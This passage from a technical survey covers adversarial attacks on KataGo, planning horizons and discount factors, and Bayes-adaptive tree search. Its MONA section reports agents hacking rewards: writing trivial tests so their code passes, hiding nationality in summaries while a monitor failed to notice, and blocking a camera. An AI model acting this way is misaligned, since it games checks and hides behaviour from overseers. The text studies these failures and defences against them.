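Wang and colleagues also tested how much search individual positions require. They chose ten positions from games KataGo had lost with 1,600 simulations per move, each at the last point where it could still have won. With 500,000 simulations, KataGo preferred a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary in those games had trained only against KataGo with at most 256 simulations. A later version, trained against up to 131,072, set traps that took longer to play out. In 25 sampled games, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in the earlier version's games. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move after 1 billion.

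### Tests of defences

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with cyclic groups. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, a version of KataGo and an adversary trained in turn for nine rounds, each learning to beat the other. In the other, a new Go program used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's.

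| Defence | Attack | Attacker's win rate, by simulations per move for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attack | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million |
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2024 | Larger cyclic groups | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Final adversary of the series | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
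| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 78% at 65,536 |

Each attack in the table after the first is a new adversary trained against that defence. The defences worked well against a fixed attack. The version of KataGo trained on cyclic positions never lost to the original adversary. Retraining an adversary usually took much less compute than training the defender. The separately trained adversary in the table took 5% of the defender's training compute, and the one for the May 2024 network took 9%. The transformer was an exception, because it had little training of its own and its attacker took more than four times as much compute in total.

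Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how quickly a program's win rate against an attacker rises as the program searches more. For comparison, they let each program play against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. Against the strongest attacks, every defended program improved more slowly than it did against its copy. Against some weaker attacks, extra search helped quickly, as the fall from 81% to 4% shows.

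### What comes from the network and what comes from the search

The main error is in the network. Adding cyclic positions to KataGo's training data, without changing the search method, let it win all 50 games against the original adversary with 32 simulations per move. Without that training, KataGo couldn't win most games even with 10 million simulations per move. The transformer had the same weakness, so the convolutional architecture isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program plays only against opponents that choose moves as it does.

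The compute needed to overcome the error depends on the search. Against the passing attack, a few simulations were enough to reveal the consequences. In a cyclic trap, the network's values remain wrong for many moves, so neither the averages nor the network's choice of moves leads the search towards the danger. A commenter on *Beyond the Board Exploring AI Robustness Through Go* suggests that some attacks delay the collapse beyond what the network can predict, and that the search then explores the critical line too little. KataGo's developer replies that two of these attacks still use cyclic groups, so they may not be separate weaknesses.

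A search without a network wouldn't solve the problem. With 200 legal moves per position, a billion simulations can't cover all four-move sequences, and the capture may be eight or more moves away. The experiments didn't compare search rules on the same network, so they don't show that AlphaZero's rule allocates simulations worse here than another rule would. They also don't show that these positions have the structure of the D-chain, although both require the search to continue through a long series of moves that look bad or irrelevant.

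### Average strength and the worst case

KataGo's network with 4,096 simulations per move is much stronger than the best human players, but it loses almost every game to an adversary that human amateurs can beat. Wang and colleagues also report that an attack by Finbarr Timbers and others won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero that used 800 simulations per move, the same number as in training.

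A playing-strength rating averages over games against particular opponents, while a worst-case guarantee has to hold in every position, including those an opponent deliberately seeks out. If a fatal pattern occurs in one in a million ordinary games, a test of 100,000 games has a 90% chance of missing it, but an opponent who knows the pattern can try to produce it in every game. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the cyclic attack from game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. If a network gives a lost position a 99% chance of winning, ε₀ in the leaf-error bound is close to the whole range of values, so the bound guarantees almost nothing, however rare such positions are.

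Smaller games allow a more direct test, because exact solvers can identify every correct move. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares AlphaZero-style programs with such solvers in Connect Four and Chomp, where players take turns removing parts of a grid. The programs learned to play well but didn't consistently choose correct moves in full games or in randomly sampled positions. An additional training signal brought their play much closer to the solvers', especially in Chomp, which suggests the standard training signal was part of the problem.

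## Shorter planning horizons when the model is wrong

The planners described so far use a correct simulator, so their errors come from limited sampling or from bad evaluations at the leaves. Outside games, an agent often has to learn its simulator from data. More simulations then bring the agent closer to the best policy for the learned model, but that policy may perform poorly in the real world.

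Errors in a learned model also compound, because the planner feeds each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one. If each step has an independent 2% chance of going wrong, a 10-step prediction has an 82% chance of being entirely correct, and a 44-step prediction has only a 41% chance. One response is to give less weight to rewards in the distant future. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that planning with a smaller discount factor than the true one can produce a better policy, even when computing time is unlimited.

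### The bound

Their agent sees n samples of the next state for every state and action, and uses the observed frequencies as its transition probabilities. It then computes the exact optimal policy of this estimated model with a planning discount factor γ. The agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and Rmax. Its loss is the amount by which its policy falls short of the best one in the real world, under the true discount factor γ_eval. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in every state is at most

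Rmax (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2Rmax / (1 − γ)²) √( ln(2|S||A||Π_γ|/δ) / (2n) )

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ under some transition probabilities.

The first term is a truncation term, which accounts for the error from undervaluing late rewards and falls to 0 as γ rises to γ_eval. The second is an estimation term, which grows with γ and shrinks as 1/√n. The proof of the estimation term combines the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality with the union bound, as for sparse sampling, but here the union bound covers every policy the planner might choose. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the range of the values, and the other from errors adding up over successive steps.

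At γ = 0, only the policy that always takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal, provided there are no ties. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal, and any that could be optimal at a lower γ still can be. The proof takes transition probabilities that make a policy optimal at a low γ and adds a chance of staying in place at each step. This slows movement between states enough to offset the higher γ, so the same policy remains optimal. Unless every state offers the same maximum reward, at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies can be optimal for γ close to 1, which is 256 out of 1,024 for ten states and two actions. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) estimated the number of potentially optimal policies in random MDPs and found that it grows gradually with γ, so small changes in γ allow fine control over it.

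Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting in statistics. A curve with many adjustable parameters can pass through a few noisy data points exactly and still predict new points badly. Similarly, a planner that chooses among many policies can pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

In the earlier example of a branch with ten actions, the agent could take a reward of 0.55 now or enter the branch, where each action was worth 0.5 but the highest estimate was almost always 0.6. Suppose the branch gives its reward one step later and the true discount factor is 1. With a planning discount factor of 0.9, the branch looks worth at most 0.54, so the agent correctly takes the 0.55. But if one action really were worth 0.6, planning with the lower discount factor would reduce the agent's reward by 0.05.

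### The best discount for two amounts of data

Take ten states, two actions, Rmax = 1, γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. If we set the number of policies to its maximum of 1,024 for every γ, calculus gives the discount at which the bound is lowest:

γ = 1 − 4 √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / (2n) )

This is 0.67 for 1,000 samples per state and action, and 0.967 for 100,000.

| Planning discount | Truncation term | Estimation term, n = 1,000 | Total, n = 1,000 | Estimation term, n = 100,000 | Total, n = 100,000 |
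|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.0 | 0.7 | 98.7 | 0.1 | 98.1 |
| 0.67 | 97.0 | 1.5 | **98.5** | 0.2 | 97.1 |
| 0.9 | 90.0 | 16.5 | 106.5 | 1.7 | 91.7 |
| 0.967 | 69.7 | 151.5 | 221.2 | 15.2 | **84.9** |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1,650 | 1,650 | 165 | 165 |

No policy can lose more than 100, so even the best totals guarantee very little. By this formula, planning with the true discount becomes the best choice only at about 1.1 million samples per state and action. The discount with the lowest bound may not work best in practice.

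In this example, the number of policies matters less than the comparison with overfitting would suggest. Going from one policy to 1,024 raises the estimation term by only 43%, while the factor 1/(1 − γ)² grows from 1 to 10,000 as γ rises from 0 to 0.99. A lower discount factor therefore helps mainly by limiting how far errors accumulate. The number of policies matters more in larger problems, because its logarithm can grow in proportion to the number of states.

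### Experiments with random MDPs and UCT

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The agent learned its model from 5 to 50 random trajectories of ten steps each. The best planning discount averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. Several discounts can give the same policy, and breaking these ties at random may have lowered the averages. But an intermediate discount also gave a lower loss than either extreme, as predicted. Choosing the discount by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from the model, did nearly as well as the best fixed discount at every data size. *POMRL* (2022) found that prior knowledge of the transitions lengthens the best horizon, as more data does.

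In another experiment, UCT had a correct simulator but a limited number of simulations. The task was RockSample, in which a robot looks for valuable rocks that it can't identify with certainty. Episodes often last hundreds of steps, but UCT was tested at search depths up to 20 and did best at an intermediate one. The best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. Jiang and colleagues explain that a search tree is itself an inaccurate model built from samples. The theorem assumes exact planning, so it doesn't cover this case.

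### Approximate values and limited data

A lower discount factor can also help when the error is in the value function. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (2008), Petrik and Scherrer trained a Tetris player with approximate value iteration. Every cleared line counts the same in Tetris, so the natural discount factor is 1. At 1, the player cleared about 4,000 lines per game, but at values between 0.84 and 0.88 it cleared just over 20,000.

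They bound the loss by the same truncation term plus an approximation error of at most 2βε Rmax/(1 − β)³, where β is the planning discount and ε measures the error of each update. The best β is below the true discount γ whenever

ε > (1 − γ)² / (2(1 + 2γ))

For γ = 0.99 the threshold is only 0.000017, so under the bound a lower discount is better in almost any practical case. However, Petrik and Scherrer prove that the approximation error grows no faster than 1/(1 − β) as β approaches 1, so the bound greatly exaggerates the benefit. Their second explanation is that rewards in Tetris are sparse. Clearing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average, while approximation errors arise at every step, so a lower discount removes more error than reward. By this argument, when the true discount is 0.99, lowering it helps only if ε is at least 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5 that their assumptions allow, so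 neither explanation fully accounts for the Tetris result.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied temporal-difference learning, which repeatedly moves the estimated value of a state towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. They proved that lowering the discount from γ_eval to γ is equivalent to keeping γ_eval, rescaling the rewards and the learning rate, and adding the penalty

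λ V(s)², where λ = (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ)

Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 gives a penalty weight of λ = 0.05. The penalty discourages large value estimates, which can reduce the effect of random errors. In simulated robot tasks with at most 200,000 steps of experience, lower discount factors generally did better with less data, but the best discount factor varied widely between tasks.

### When a lower discount does not help

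If the model is accurate, planning with a lower discount factor can save computation but can't improve the policy. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) bounds the loss from lowering the discount factor, using properties of the rewards and transitions.

Amit and colleagues found that lowering the discount also helps less when the data are uneven or the process mixes fast. The penalty applies each time the learner visits a state, so rarely visited states receive little of it, although their estimates are the least reliable. In a fast-mixing process, the current state soon depends little on the starting state. Even a short run then gives a representative sample of the states, so the estimates need less correction. Fast mixing can also reduce the error from a short horizon. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning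 and Q-Planning* (2026) proves, for a known model and under a mixing condition, that the error from a finite horizon shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows, even without discounting.

The evidence is mixed for agents that can't observe the full state. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2024) concludes that shorter horizons may be especially useful for such agents. But an agent that has to make several observations before it can act well needs a horizon long enough to include their benefit. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an ordinary planner with one that also values information. At a discount factor of 0.99, the second planner's success rate was 7 percentage points higher on a diagnosis task and 22 points higher on a bandit task. At 0.9 the advantage disappeared, because both planners had become short-sighted.

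A similar trade-off appears in training agents that use the command line. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) bounds the error of an agent that learns by imitating the first H steps of example runs. Using the full runs removes the bias from cutting them short but makes the estimation term largest. Increasing H lowers the bound only while the bias falls faster than the estimation term rises.

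*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) varies the planning horizon by state. Its method learns how much the model's errors add up around each state and plans further ahead where the model is more accurate. In the paper's experiments, this made policy learning more efficient.

### Discount, depth and budget

A lower discount, a depth limit and a small budget can all make a planner neglect late rewards, but they work differently.

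| Change | Effect on late rewards | Effect of more simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Lower discount | All shrink, but none disappears | The planner approaches the best plan for the lower discount |
| Depth limit, with leaves valued at 0 | They count normally up to the limit and not at all beyond it | The planner approaches the best plan of that length |
| Smaller budget | Depends on the search rule, prior and rollouts | The restriction weakens |

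(The middle column describes the change itself, and the last assumes a search that converges.)

With a planning discount of 0.5, a reward of 1,000 ten steps away is worth about 1 now, so a large enough late reward can still determine the decision. A depth limit of nine steps excludes that reward, unless the leaf values include later rewards. AlphaZero's leaf values do, because its network predicts the final result of the game.

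A budget limit acts like a depth limit when the search is nearly uniform, as in breadth-first search. But optimistic planning can search hundreds of steps deep with 800 expansions, and a learned prior can lead a search directly to a distant reward. So a planner with a small budget may still account for late rewards.

When rollouts continue to the end of a run, a small budget mainly adds noise. In the corridor example with five simulations, UCT wrongly stopped because the floor happened to give way in the fifth simulation. It had looked far enough ahead, since the fourth simulation had already collected the reward in the third room. In RockSample, a depth limit helped by reducing such noise, because there are fewer short plans than long ones and each can get more simulations. A small budget also doesn't correct a wrong model, since it adds random errors to the model's own.

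### Delayed payoffs and delayed harm

A short horizon could make an agent safer by ruling out plans whose reward comes late. An agent that considers only the next few steps has no reason to disable a sensor now if the undeserved reward for doing so would come after those steps.

However, the same agent fails to foresee delayed harm. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0.5 now and a loss of 10 five steps later. With a discount of 0.9, the loss counts as 5.9 and the agent avoids the action. With a discount of 0.5, the loss counts as only 0.31 and the agent takes the action. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested planners alongside a safety shield that overrides dangerous actions. In a simulated navigation task, a planner that planned five steps ahead triggered the shield less often and collected more reward than one that planned a single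 step ahead. Planning nine steps ahead eventually gave the same performance as five. All of these planners also used a learned estimate of long-term value, and the shortest horizon would probably have done worse without it.

The theory of Jiang and colleagues doesn't support the safety argument, because it measures loss by the true reward. Its case for a short horizon also weakens as the agent collects more data and its model improves. If the reward is wrong, a better model may only help the agent exploit the mistake.

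### Evidence from MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a short horizon as protection against wrong rewards. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It is a training method from Google DeepMind, not a form of tree search. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA trains the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximizes

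immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, and it must not depend on what happens afterwards. The agent can therefore learn long-term plans that the overseer understands, but training gives it no incentive to set up later rewards that the overseer didn't foresee.

The method targets reward hacking that takes several steps, where an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary training in three settings:

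- **Writing code.** A language model first wrote tests and then a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. Ordinary training produced very simple tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Loan decisions.** A model summarized an application and then decided from the summary alone. It was supposed to ignore nationality, but the data rewarded using it. With ordinary training, the model hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, and a monitor failed to notice. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect performance.
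- **Camera Dropbox.** In a small grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. An agent with a long optimization horizon blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. With a horizon of one step, it pushed in only one.

Camera Dropbox comes closest to planning, because the researchers computed the policies exactly and could vary the horizon. Longer horizons made hacking more likely. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without hacking at some horizons.

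MONA's protection depended on the source of the approval. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the results when a frozen copy of a model finished the task. The hidden use of nationality returned, even though training still optimized only one step at a time. Tree search usually gets its leaf values from rollouts or from a network trained on outcomes, so limiting its depth would probably not give the same protection as MONA.

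MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers. It also can't rule out longer hacks, because the first step may happen to earn immediate reward or approval. Looking further ahead doesn't always improve performance, either. In one constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Protection against delayed harm depends on an overseer who foresees it, and an agent would find it hard to learn brilliant moves that no overseer understands.

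In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. In the original data for neural-network agents, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with ideal approval led to no hacking and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may have been too poorly trained to hack.

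## Planning to explore: Bayes-adaptive tree search

An agent with a poor model can shorten its planning horizon, or it can collect more data. Collecting data usually lowers reward at first, because the agent has to try actions that look inferior. Bayesian planning treats this loss like any other loss of reward. The agent starts with a probability for each MDP it might be in, and it plans for how later observations will change those probabilities.

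### Beliefs as part of the state

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, describe the standard construction. Let h be the history of states and actions so far, and P(M | h) the probability the agent now gives to the MDP M. Each state s becomes a pair (s, h). Taking action a leads to the next state s′, with a and s′ added to the history, with probability

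Σ P(M | h) × P_M(s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over all candidate MDPs. The result is a larger MDP, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. The agent doesn't know which of the original MDPs it is in, but it knows its own prior, so it knows the transition probabilities of the larger one. An exact planner for the larger MDP is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected discounted reward under the prior.

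Suppose an agent chooses between two levers at every step, with γ = 0.9. The old lever always pays 0.5, so pulling it forever is worth 5. The new lever either pays 1 every time, with probability p, or never pays. One pull settles which. If it pays, the agent keeps pulling it and collects 10 in total. Otherwise the agent returns to the old lever one step late, which is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Trying the new lever is therefore worth

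10p + 4.5(1 − p) = 4.5 + 5.5p

This exceeds 5 when p is above 1/11. With p = 0.2, trying the new lever is worth 5.6, even though the first pull yields only 0.2 on average. With p = 0.05, trying it is worth 4.775, so an exact planner never pulls it. The planner needs no separate exploration bonus, because the later rewards already include the value of the information. An agent that discounts more heavily explores less. At γ = 0.5, the threshold for p rises from 1/11 to 1/3.

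### The size of the belief tree

If both levers paid out at random with unknown probabilities, there would be 4²⁰ possible histories after 20 pulls, or about 1.1 trillion. In this small problem, only the number of successes and failures of each lever matters, which leaves 1,771 cases. But a larger MDP needs separate counts for every state and action. *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search* (Dimitrakakis, 2009) notes that the tree is infinitely large in most problems of interest.

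Sparse sampling can search such a tree, but its running time grows exponentially with depth. Applying UCT directly is also slow, because the planner has to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule at every node a simulation visits. Each update takes a lot of computation for all but the simplest priors.

### BAMCP

Guez and colleagues avoid these updates in their planner BAMCP (Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning). Each simulation starts by drawing one MDP from the agent's current beliefs. It then runs as an ordinary UCT simulation in that MDP, using a tree whose nodes are histories.

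A simulation can keep the same MDP throughout, even though the simulated agent learns as it goes, because the share of simulations with a given MDP at a node equals the probability that Bayes' rule would assign to it there. In the lever example with p = 0.2, one simulation in five draws a good lever. Only those simulations can reach the node "tried the new lever and it paid", so the share with a good lever is 1 at that node. This equality between shares and probabilities holds only if the choice of action within the tree depends on the history and not on the MDP drawn. Otherwise the simulated agent would act on information that the real agent lacks.

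BAMCP also samples the MDP lazily, generating a transition probability only when the simulation needs it. In a maze with 264 states, this made planning 35 times faster. Lazy sampling is essential when the world is infinite, because sampling a complete MDP would never finish.

The rollout policy comes from Q-learning, which estimates action values from the agent's real experience without a model. Following these estimates exactly would favour what the agent already knows, so the rollouts in the experiments used a random action half the time.

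Guez and colleagues' theorem states that, with a suitable exploration constant c, the estimated value of the current state converges in probability to within ε/(1 − γ) of the Bayes-optimal value, where ε is the reward below which BAMCP cuts off a simulation. They also state that the bias shrinks as ln N/N after N simulations. Their proof shows that BAMCP's simulations have the same distribution as those of UCT on the Bayes-adaptive MDP, then applies Kocsis and Szepesvári's analysis. Shah and colleagues found a gap in that analysis, so the rate lacks a valid proof. The theorem gives any c above Rmax/(1 − γ) as an example of a suitable constant. This threshold is 20 for rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.95, but the main experiments used c = 3.

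Later work on UCT fixes part of this problem. *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022) uses Shah and colleagues' larger polynomial bonus to search over beliefs about a hidden state. Cömer and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis of that bonus to random transitions, which a belief tree always has because the next belief depends on what the agent observes. Their result requires a single best action, but exploration problems often have ties. For example, two untried levers with the same prior are equally good to try first.

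### Experiments with BAMCP

Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with other Bayesian methods on four small problems. BFS3, described below, is a tree search that keeps upper and lower bounds. SBOSS draws several MDPs and combines them optimistically. BEB plans in the average MDP with a bonus for rarely tried actions.

| | Double-loop, 9 states | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Maze, 264 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
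| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965.2 |
| BFS3 | 382.2 | 66 | 10.4 | 240.9 |
| SBOSS | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671.3 |
| BEB | 386 | 67.5 | 10 | 184.6 |

(Mean total reward over 1,000 to 20,000 steps, at 0.25 to 1.5 seconds of planning per step. Each method used its best parameters for each problem.)

BAMCP did best on all four problems, with the largest margins on the larger ones. Its reward rose with planning time, while SBOSS got worse when it drew more MDPs, because combining them made it too optimistic. In an infinite grid where the rewards followed a pattern of rows and columns, BAMCP collected more reward with the correct prior than with one that swapped rows and columns. A Bayes-optimal policy is optimal only on average over the prior, so better planning doesn't make up for a wrong prior.

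### When the budget is too small to reach the payoff

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) notes that BAMCP's convergence guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many simulations. The lever example shows how a small simulation budget affects exploration.

Suppose p is 0.2 and the tree contains only the current decision, with random rollouts below it. A rollout pulls each lever half the time whatever it has observed, so it earns an average of 0.35 per step after either first choice, or 3.15 over the remaining nine steps. The estimated value is therefore 0.2 + 3.15 = 3.35 for trying the new lever and 0.5 + 3.15 = 3.65 for pulling the old one. These estimates differ only in the immediate reward. They include no value for the information gained from the first pull, because the rollout policy ignores it. The same is true of BAMCP's learned rollouts, which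 don't change with what happens in the simulation.

The value of information can therefore come only from decisions inside the tree. In this example, the agent pulls the old lever until the choices in the tree are right for the first five steps, because trying the new lever looks better only after that. This holds for any fixed mix of the two levers in the rollouts.

This error doesn't correct itself as more real steps pass. An agent that pulls the old lever learns nothing, so it faces the same planning problem at the next step. Unless chance makes one of its searches favour the new lever, it continues indefinitely with a policy worth 5 instead of 5.6. In a game, by contrast, a program that misjudges one position usually faces a different one on its next move.

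Guez and colleagues also tested BAMCP on a problem with a known exact solution, the choice between a lever that always gives a reward of 0.5 and one with an unknown success rate. Suppose the agent started with a uniform prior and has seen 16 successes and 18 failures on the uncertain lever. Its mean estimate of the success rate is then 0.472, but for γ = 0.95 the uncertain lever is still the better choice, with an expected discounted return of 10.088 against 10.084. BAMCP converges slowly in such cases. If the simulated returns had a standard deviation of 1, it would need about 50,000 simulations per lever to reduce the standard error to the size of this difference, although a mistake would reduce the expected return by only about 0.004.

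Under-exploration costs more when a large payoff lies behind a long series of unrewarding steps, a weakness of UCT that Guez and colleagues acknowledge.

One remedy is to reward the agent directly for gaining information, as in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*. This extra reward can't improve an exact Bayesian planner's expected return under its own beliefs, because the planner already maximizes that. If the extra reward is too large, the agent gives up task reward to gather information it can't use.

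### ρUCT and the approximation of AIXI

AIXI is a theoretical agent that plans exactly under a prior covering every computable environment. No computer can run it. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) present what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*. They replace the prior with context tree weighting, which averages over many models of how recent history predicts the next observation, and the exact planner with a Monte Carlo tree search called ρUCT.

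ρUCT is UCT with histories as nodes. At best, therefore, it approaches the right decision for its model as the number of simulations grows, with no useful bound at a fixed budget. An optimality result for AIXI does not carry over to the approximation, because it assumes both the full prior and exact planning.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that ρUCT treats the model as a black box and makes no use of its structure. When the model is a mixture of candidate environments, the worst-case time per decision is of order

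simulations × horizon × candidate environments × actions

With 1,000 simulations, a horizon of 10, 100 candidates and 5 actions, the product is 5 million. BAMCP avoids consulting all 100 candidates at every simulated step by drawing a single candidate at the root.

### A guarantee lost and regained

Some learning algorithms are proven to explore enough, whatever the true MDP is. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) analyses such algorithms, called PAC-MDP, which learn near-optimal behaviour from a polynomial number of samples. The best known is R-MAX, in which the agent follows the best plan in a model that assigns the highest possible value to every state-action pair tried fewer than m times.

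That plan either earns nearly as much as the optimal policy or has a reasonable chance of leading to an unfamiliar pair. Since each pair stops being unfamiliar after m visits, the number of poor episodes is limited. The argument assumes that the planner finds the plan.

This argument can fail with UCT, as in the 20-room D-chain with halved exit rewards, where exiting from the first room gives a reward of 0.475. Suppose the agent has learned everything except what happens when it goes on from the last room. In R-MAX's model, that action has value 1, so an agent with an exact planner walks to the end and tries it. UCT's simulations would almost never get that far, so an agent using UCT exits from the first room in every episode. It gains no new data, so its model never changes and the number of poor episodes has no limit, even though the model is as optimistic as the proof requires.

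*Integrating Sample-Based Planning and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Walsh, Goschin and Littman, 2010) gives sufficient criteria for a model-based reinforcement learner to keep its sample efficiency when its planner is replaced with a sampling-based one. It also introduces forward search sparse sampling (FSSS), a planner that meets these criteria.

FSSS builds the same kind of tree as sparse sampling, but one path at a time, and keeps an upper and a lower bound on every value. At each state it takes the action with the highest upper bound. Among the sampled next states, it follows the one with the widest gap between its bounds, weighted by how often that state occurred in the sample. With k actions, C samples per action and depth H, it matches sparse sampling after at most (kC)^H paths, and often much sooner.

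In the chain, FSSS needs one path to establish that leaving the first room is worth 0.475. The upper bound for continuing is still 1, so it recommends continuing. If leaving ends the run, FSSS reaches the unfamiliar action within 21 paths. More importantly, if the budget runs out early, FSSS overrates the parts of the tree it hasn't finished, apart from sampling error, so the agent goes there, whereas UCT's averages can underrate those parts and lead the agent to avoid them.

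### BFS3

Asmuth and Littman (2012), in *Learning is planning*, apply FSSS to the belief tree. They call the result BFS3, and they reject UCT for this purpose because it "typically will under-explore". Their theorem states that, with high probability, BFS3 is approximately Bayes-optimal on all but a polynomial number of steps. It has two conditions:

- With the given budget, FSSS would estimate values accurately if it had the true MDP as its simulator.
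- After N observations of a state-action pair, the agent's beliefs about that pair are accurate.

The agent ignores observations of a state-action pair after the first N, so with S states and A actions its beliefs can change at most N × S × A times. If an estimate is wrong even though the budget would be sufficient in the true MDP, the agent must still have something to learn in that part of the tree. The error is then an overestimate, which attracts the agent and leads to one of these belief changes.

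The first condition assumes that most of the difficulty of planning is already solved. In the worst case, it requires a number of paths that grows exponentially with depth, and Asmuth and Littman call their premise that a small budget is enough "theoretically dubious but practically reasonable". Even a moderate setting of 1,000 paths of depth 15, with four actions and five samples per action, has a limit of 6 million simulator calls per decision.

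They tested BFS3 in Wumpus World, a 4 × 4 maze with pits and a monster, where exploring can be fatal. The average reward was 0.267 with 500 paths per step, 0.358 with 1,000 and 0.499 with 5,000. A tuned method that adds a bonus for uncertainty scored 0.508. An earlier version, *Approaching Bayes-optimality using Monte-Carlo tree search* (Asmuth and Littman, 2011), reports much higher figures for BFS3, from 0.629 with 500 paths to 0.695 with 10,000. Reward rises with the number of paths in both versions, but BFS3 beats the bonus method only in the earlier one.

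BFS3 has the more useful guarantee, but BAMCP collected four times as much reward in Guez and colleagues' maze. They explain that in a maze without intermediate rewards, BFS3's upper bounds stay too high until it has searched the whole tree down to the depth of the solution, even if one of its simulations has already solved the maze. BAMCP's averages shift towards a successful path as soon as it finds one. Relying on averages in this way also misdirects UCT's search in the chain.

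*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) presents a later planner that has a finite-sample guarantee for its planning without using optimism. On a 5 × 5 grid, the planner's faster version took 5.3 seconds per episode, compared with 54 for BFS3 and 172 for BAMCP.

### One-step planning that keeps its guarantee

A planner can keep an exploration guarantee without searching deeply. Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2019) prove this for learners that look only one step ahead, in *Tight Regret Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Greedy Policies*. They consider episodes of H steps in an MDP with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1.

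When the model is known, the method is real-time dynamic programming. It stores a value for every state and time step, with each value initially set to the highest possible total reward. At each step, the agent takes the action that looks best according to the immediate reward and the stored values of the next states. It then replaces the stored value of its current state with the value of that action.

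Two facts give the bound. The stored values never fall below the true optimal values, and they never rise. Efroni and colleagues then show that the difference between the stored value at the start of an episode and the true value of the policy followed equals the expected total decrease in stored values during that episode. A policy can therefore be poor only if following it reduces the stored values. There are SH of these values, none can fall by more than H, and so the expected total regret is at most

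SH²

over any number of episodes. With ten states and ten steps this is 1,000. An episode can lose at most 10, so the bound says nothing about the first 100 episodes, but over 100,000 episodes the average loss is at most 0.01.

In the 20-room chain, an agent that plans only one step ahead reaches the last room in its first episode if the value of a finished run is set to 0. The stored value of every room ahead is at least 1, so continuing always looks better than leaving. UCT fails on this chain even with billions of simulations.

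When the agent must also learn the model, Efroni and colleagues add confidence bonuses to the estimated rewards and transitions. EULER, an existing learner, solves its whole model before each episode. Their greedy version of it has regret of order √(HSAT) after T steps, up to logarithmic factors, which matches both the original and the best possible rate. It also reduces computation per episode by a factor of S.

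### Why the direction of the error matters

These results differ from UCT's failure in the direction of the planning error and in what happens to that error after the agent acts. In Efroni and colleagues' method, the stored values are too high with high probability, and a disappointing episode lowers them permanently, so each mistake uses up part of a fixed amount of optimism. FSSS stores no values, but it also overestimates when it runs out of time, and each visit to an overrated region gives the agent more data. UCT can underrate an action, and if the agent then avoids that action, it never makes an observation that would reveal the error.

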